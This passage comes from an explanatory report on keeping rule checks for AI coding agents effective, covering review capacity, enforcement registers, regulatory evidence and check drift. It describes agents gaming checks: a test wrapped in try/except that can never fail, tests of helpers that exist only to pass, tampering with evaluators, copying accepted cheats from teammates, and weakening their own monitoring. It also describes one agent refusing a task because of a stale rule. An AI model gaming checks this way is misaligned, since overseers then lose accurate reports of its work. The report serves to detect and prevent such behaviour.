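Here f is the share of changes that rely on outdated knowledge, and ρ is the share that people review. If each change depends on five facts and each fact has a 1% chance of being out of date, f = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the affected ones they read:

| Changes per day | Share reviewed | Affected changes | Caught | Escaped |
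|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 49.0 | 3.9 | 45.1 |

The reviewers catch the same number in both cases, but the number that escape rises from one a day to 45. An affected change may still be correct. Gholinejad proposes that people approve the project's decisions and interfaces, which change rarely, and that automatic gates check every change against them. This saves reviewers' time, but an error in an approved decision affects every change the gates check against it.

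The model shows that a fixed number of reviewers can't keep up with unlimited output, but the claim that people skip slow approvals is an assumption. Gholinejad reports no measured effect of the proposed system. An organisation can also refuse to let work proceed without a review, which limits agents to the speed of their reviewers. Gholinejad accepts that this works but objects that it gives up most of the benefit of faster agents.

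A different weakness of compulsory review is that a tired reviewer can click "approve" without reading. The model omits this effect because it treats d as constant. If d fell from 80% to 20% on a day with 100 changes, 3.9 affected changes would escape instead of 1.0, though the log would contain an approval for every change. Neither Gholinejad nor Johnson and Naimi measured approval fatigue. An organisation can measure it among its own staff by planting known errors, as in the test of the oversight rule, and comparing the catch rate on quiet and busy days. If the rate falls sharply on busy days, fewer but more careful reviews may catch more than a review of everything.

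### An enforcement register

An enforcement register lists every atomic rule with the check that covers it, so that the organisation can see which rules nobody enforces. For the five sample rules, it might look like this:

| Rule | Check | Level | If the check can't run | Left for people | Who may grant a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit rule | Character count at the merge | Block unless overridden | Hold the merge | Nothing | A maintainer, for one commit |
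| Transfer rule | Running total before each payment | Block unless overridden | Refuse the payment | Whether two accounts belong to one recipient | The finance director, for one payment |
| Personal-data rule | List of recipients, then a judge, before each email | Block unless overridden | Hold the email | Emails the judge can't decide | The privacy officer, for one email and only where the law allows it |
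| Reasoning rule | Test of each grader's input before a training run | Block always | Do not start the run | Whether a summary reveals the reasoning | Nobody |
| Oversight rule | Tests of the stop control and logs before release, planted errors afterwards | Block always if a control is missing, otherwise record | Delay the release | Whether oversight is effective | Nobody |

The oversight rule combines several duties, so a real register would give each of them its own row. Each row should also list the rule's owner, the estimated miss rate, and the date the check last caught a violation planted to test it. A check that has reported no violations for a year may cover a rule that everyone follows, or it may have stopped working.

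Rules that exist only as written instructions belong in the register too, with "none" in the column for the check. Agents follow many of these rules, but the organisation has no record of when they don't.

### A month with ten rules

A register makes it easy to count how many rules have checks, and the count can be badly misleading. Imagine a company with ten rules. Six have exact checks at a gate and two have model judges at a gate. For the remaining two, staff examine a random 5% of actions afterwards. In one month, agents attempt 70 violations:

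| Kind of check | Rules | Violations | Share caught | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check at a gate | 6 | 40 | 99% | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| Model judge at a gate | 2 | 20 | 90% | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% sample afterwards | 2 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Total | 10 | 70 | 83% | 58.1 | 11.9 |

The figures are averages, so they include fractions. The company can truthfully report that gates cover 80% of its rules, that 86% of violations concern those rules, or that its checks catch 83% of violations. A reader couldn't tell from any of these figures that the two rules without a gate account for 9.5 of the 11.9 undetected violations, or about 80%. In the table, "caught" covers both violations that a gate prevented and violations that the sample found later, when the harm may already have happened.

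The table also helps the company decide what to improve:

| Improvement | Additional violations caught |
|---|---|
| Make the exact checks perfect | 0.4 |
| Double the sample to 10% | 0.5 |
| Improve the judges from 90% to 95% | 1.0 |
| Replace the samples with judges that catch 60% | 5.5 |

Even a mediocre judge on the last two rules would catch more violations than all the other improvements together. It could also produce many false blocks, so the company might start by having it only record violations. The calculation counts every violation equally, but the gap matters even more if one of the sampled rules prevents serious harm and the exact checks mostly enforce formatting.

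In practice, the company would not know the number of violations in the third row. A 5% sample contains none of the ten violations about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a manager could easily take an empty report as good news. Each violation found in a sample represents about 20 in total. If sampling turns up six in a year, the best estimate is 120, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44 to 261. For sampled rules, the register should therefore give an estimate and a range instead of the number found.

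### What a passed check proves to a regulator

A verdict of "satisfied" means that a program found no breach of one atomic rule in the evidence it read. To conclude that the company obeyed the law, a regulator would also have to accept that the evidence was complete and came from the right version of the system, that the program applied the rule correctly, and that the atomic rules together covered the legal duty. Garg and colleagues estimate that 67 of HIPAA's 84 disclosure clauses contain at least one condition that a program can't settle, so a hospital could pass every automatic check and still have broken any of those 67 clauses.

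Seck notes that one purpose of the EU AI Act's logging duty is to let people monitor a system after it reaches the market. The logs provide evidence of what the system did, but recording an action doesn't certify that it complied with the rules. A log of every email that a gate allowed also includes the ones it should have blocked, and a regulator with a better checker could find them years later. The Act's presumption of compliance applies to systems that follow the official European standards, not to checks a company designed for itself.

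How the company made the log affects its weight as evidence. Seck argues that institutions need to record reasoning as it happens, because an explanation written afterwards may not match it. In Seck's design, each entry contains a digest of the previous one, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain that follows. This shows tampering only if somebody outside the company has a copy of a recent digest, since the company could otherwise rebuild the chain. An intact chain also can't show that the original entries were true. Seck does not claim that the design would satisfy any particular law, and Koch makes a similar reservation about evidence gates.

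FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, launched a redesign called 20x in 2025, which aims to replace much of the written description of security measures with automated validation. A program can check every day that stored data is encrypted, whereas an auditor might check once a year. But the program checks only the settings it reads, and people still have to judge whether those settings are enough.

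The company with ten rules could give a regulator its register, gate logs, waivers and undetermined cases. It could show that it stopped about 58 violations in the month and estimate how many it missed. This would be good evidence that it takes the rules seriously and knows where its checks are weak. But it would also be evidence that about a dozen violations went undetected, which the company would not have to explain if it reported only its passed checks.

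## Keeping checks true to their rules as agents and rules change

A company can manage its gates and registers carefully and still rely on checks that measure the wrong thing. A check measures something a program can observe, as a proxy for what the rule requires. The two are the same for the commit rule but differ for most rules, so an agent can pass the check and still break the rule.

### A test that can never fail

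Suppose a project requires every bug fix to come with a test that would detect the bug if it returned. The merge gate checks that the change adds a test, that the test calls the repaired function, and that all tests pass. An agent has to repair a function called `average`, which crashes on an empty list when it should return 0. The agent repairs it and adds this test:

```python
def test_average_of_empty_list():
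    try:
        assert average([]) == 0
    except Exception:
        pass
```

The last two lines make Python ignore any error, including a failed comparison, so the test passes even if `average` returns the wrong number or crashes. The gate then accepts the change, and the project has a fix without a working test, whether or not the agent did this deliberately.

A better gate also runs the new test on the old code, where it should fail. An agent could still get past this gate if its fix adds a small helper function and its test only checks whether the helper exists, because that test will fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The project can catch this with mutation testing, which here means putting the bug back into the repaired code, leaving the helper in place, and running the test again.

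| What the new test does | Gate 1: a test exists and passes | Gate 2: it also fails on the old code | Gate 3: it also fails when the bug is put back | Does the fix comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every error | Accept | Reject | Reject | No |
| Checks that the helper exists | Accept | Accept | Reject | No |
| Checks that the average is 0 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Yes |

Each gate is closer to the rule than the one before but takes more resources to run. Even the third gate covers only the versions of the bug that someone thought to reintroduce.

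A check that stands in for a rule can also fail when nobody is trying to get past it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, describes a guard that searched the text of agents' commands for `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved work, although the rule was about what a command does. As a result, the guard missed the same command when another option came between `git` and `reset`, and it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

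### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking also happens outside training. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, uses the term for any case where an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating the task's intent. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

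A project's choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but the rates don't predict how often an agent will game a particular merge gate. Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary as cheating, as when an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using. The estimates are imprecise too. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

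User reports are even less useful for estimating frequency. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 45 as test tampering and 87 as metric spoofing. Users can report only what they notice, and they have little reason to inspect a test that never fails.

### How cheating spreads between agents

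Many agents now work in teams and can read one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects cheating in 17 preregistered experiments. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code specially for the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for only that input.

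In most team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These results come from four of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
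| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

The last row shows why relying on a gate alone is risky. The reviewer did its job almost perfectly, but a third of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat much less often when the label was different. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why a rejected cheat still spreads. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, but Vaid did not test this.

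Describing the check to the agents had a similar effect, since it gave them an easier target than the rule. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and did not see that sentence.

A warning from an honest agent helped most when it came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when a cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was already recorded as accepted. Starting a new session also seemed to help. Among agents who continued in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

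These figures mainly describe one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The tasks were also unusual because no honest solution could pass. Agents may cheat less often when honest work can pass.

### Making a check harder to game

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which the agent can't read. Hidden tests exposed the coding agent that had passed its own tests while breaking the program's payments. For the project with the testing rule, the equivalent is a set of faulty versions of the code that the agent never sees. The agent learns something about the set from each rejection, so the set becomes less useful over time and the project has to replace the versions regularly.

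Hidden tests may add little where a good model judge already exists. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. A model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

Combining checks works best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose one check misses 20% of gamed tests and another misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of gamed tests get past both. But if everything that gets past the second check also gets past the first, 10% get past both, and the first check adds nothing. Two judges that read the same edited lines are likely to share blind spots. A judge and a mutation test probably share fewer, because the judge reads the code and the mutation test runs it. Checks that read a model's reasoning also depend on the reasoning rule.

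Staff should also examine a random sample of the changes that passed, because reviewing only the flagged changes reveals false alarms but not misses. In its review of past agent evaluations, NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating, but still warned that its tool could have missed some. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls its own counts of cheating lower bounds for the same reason. Vaid had language models read every submission that a program had flagged and a random 10% of the others.

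Finding no gamed tests in a sample limits how common they are likely to be, but doesn't rule them out. If reviewers find none among 100 random passes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. In a project that merges 2,000 changes a month, up to about 60 could still have passed with gamed tests.

### Keeping the agent away from the rules, the checker and the record

None of these remedies works if the agent can change the check. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for two ways an agent can raise its score without doing better work. It can tamper with the evaluator by changing how a program computes or reports the result, or it can read data it was not supposed to have. In the project with the testing rule, an agent could edit the gate's script to accept every test, or find the hidden faulty versions and write a test that fails on exactly those. In October 2026,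 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

The agent therefore must not be able to edit the rule, the checker or the record. It could change the rule to make anything compliant, change the checker to pass work that breaks the rule, or change the record so that nobody could find out afterwards what happened. As with the data-flow analysis of graders, the server should use checks that the agent can't change, and it should record the verdict itself. The environment that runs the agent's code during testing should have no access to the script that records the result.

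Agents can still help to improve the rules. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, agents could add log entries without asking, but needed the owner's explicit approval to edit a rule or a check. They could therefore propose better rules but could not relax existing ones on their own.

Letting agents add to a log also risks putting personal data in it. When one agent removed a personal identifier from a file, it copied the identifier into the log entry about the removal, which the secret scanner did not check. If nobody can alter the log, the identifier stays there. Someone other than the agent needs the authority to remove personal data from the log and should record each removal.

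### From an incident to a permanent check

Developers can't foresee every way an agent will break a project's rules, so they have to add checks as failures appear. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked over twelve weeks. Davis, a professor of software engineering, used Anthropic's Claude to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. Claude wrote about 420,000 lines of production code, and Davis read almost none of it.

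One failure concerned the boundaries between the system's components. Davis had written down which components could cross which boundaries, and used a group of agents to audit the code against these rules. When the code grew too large for one agent to read at once, Davis divided it into zones and had the agents audit each zone separately. The audits were expensive and gave different results from one run to the next. Meanwhile, boundary violations accumulated.

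Davis concluded that the system's structure existed only in prose and in the code itself, where no program could look it up. He created a catalogue instead of asking the agents to audit more carefully. Each zone has an entry stating which files belong to it, what kind of boundary it has and which checks apply. At first the audit agents used the catalogue only to find where to look. Then ordinary programs that used the catalogue replaced the agents, one zone at a time.

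By the end of the study, the project had 577 code analyses of its own. Its tests, analyses, documentation and tools for managing agents came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times the size of the production code. Of the 88 incidents in Davis's notes, 35 concerned checks that detect a failure, and another 20 concerned changes to the architecture, many of which made a failure impossible. Where feasible, making a failure impossible is preferable to detecting it, because agents then have no check to game.

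*Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same project after about 20 weeks. By then, 208 commits had paired a fix with a check meant to catch the same fault if it returned. The checks caught six cases of one kind of mismatch between the code and its description, and the researchers observed no recurrence while agents built the next 56 features.

A single expert's project can show that this way of working is possible and how it is done in detail, but not how often it succeeds. Nobody built the same system without the checks, so it is also unclear whether they caused the result. Davis was both the engineer and one of the analysts, and few engineers have comparable experience or the authority to change every part of a project.

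Much of the evidence of quality also comes from the checks themselves. For example, Davis and colleagues report that a large rewrite produced no defects "under the project's checks". This is weak evidence, because users had already found documents that passed existing accessibility checkers but had lost some of their meaning. Davis responded by building validation based more closely on the accessibility standard.

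### Rules that outlast their reason

If every incident adds a rule, the rules pile up. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures in a personal repository, nearly all within six weeks. The rules grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in under three weeks. A manual clean-up cut them to 11,900 words, but three weeks later they were back above 15,000.

To find out whether old fixes were still needed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated the situations behind five failures and ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with each fix and three times without it:

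| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documentation | Check at commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Check at commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved work | Guard on commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

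Only the second row tests whether a written rule is still needed, so the results don't show that three of the fixes are obsolete. In the third row, a written ban on the dash remained in place in both conditions. In the fourth, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the guard was never triggered. In the last row, the agent refused the task because another rule required it to put off minor work when a deadline was near. The replay used an old copy of the repository with the current date, so the old deadlines looked close.

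Three runs are also too few. A model that still made a mistake in 60% of attempts would avoid it three times in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the owner would need 59 runs without a failure. The 30 runs in this experiment together cost about $3.55, so 59 would cost about $7.

Whether such a test can justify retiring a rule depends on why the rule exists. If the rule corrects a habit of an older model, a clean set of replays is a good reason to remove it. If it comes from a law, it has to stay until the law changes, even if no agent ever breaks it. A guard against deleting a database should usually stay too, because it adds little overhead and one missed deletion could be disastrous. A rule that needs the same waiver every week may have to be rewritten.

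Before removing a rule, its owner should confirm that the original reason for it has gone and that no other rule depends on it. The company can then set the check to record violations without blocking them for a few weeks. If nothing concerning appears, it can archive the rule with the date and the reason. The owner can only confirm that the original reason has gone if somebody recorded it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends also recording which model version prompted each rule and setting a date to retest it.

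### Testing the checks again after a change

A checker that worked last month can fail because something around it has changed:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model runs the agent | It breaks the rule in a way the checker doesn't recognise | A random sample of the new agent's passes |
| A new model serves as judge | Misses and false blocks become more common | The judge's verdicts on stored cases |
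| The policy changes | The checker applies the old meaning | Stored cases, after people have revised the answers |
| The agent gets a new tool | Some actions no longer reach the gate | Whether the gate stops a planted violation made with that tool |

The stored cases should include past violations, compliant work and cases that people found hard to decide. Whenever the old and new versions of a checker disagree on a case, a person should find out which is right.

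After a policy change, people have to revise the recorded answers first. Suppose the project extends its testing rule from bug fixes to new features. One stored case is a new feature without a test, and its recorded answer is "not applicable", which should now be "violated". If nobody corrects it, the outdated checker will pass its tests and the updated one will fail them.

Planted violations can make a check look better than it is. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 search the repository for outdated statements. On average, the model found 80% of 20 planted errors but only about 50% of 47 real ones, even though an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of those 47. Many of the planted errors were plain contradictions, such as a wrong file path. A company should therefore also test its checks on real past violations and not rely on a high catch rate for planted ones.

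### Recording which version decided each case

Sooner or later, somebody will find a fault in a checker that has already decided hundreds of cases. To find out which decisions it affected, the company needs a record like this for each one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | Merge request 412 |
| Rule | Testing rule, version 2 |
| Checker | Version 5 |
| Evidence | Digests of the code and the test results, and where both are stored |
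| Verdict | Satisfied, 3 November |

If a model acted as a judge, the record should also include its exact version and the text of its instructions, because changing either can change the verdict.

Suppose the project discovers on 20 November that version 5 of the checker accepted tests that ignore every error. It can list all the merge requests that version 5 passed and run the corrected version 6 on the stored evidence. It should still apply version 2 of the rule, even if version 3 is now in force, because nobody could have followed version 3 on 3 November. The project should record the new verdict next to the old one, so that later readers can see why the project merged the change. If the project has deleted the evidence for a merge request, the correct new verdict is "undetermined".
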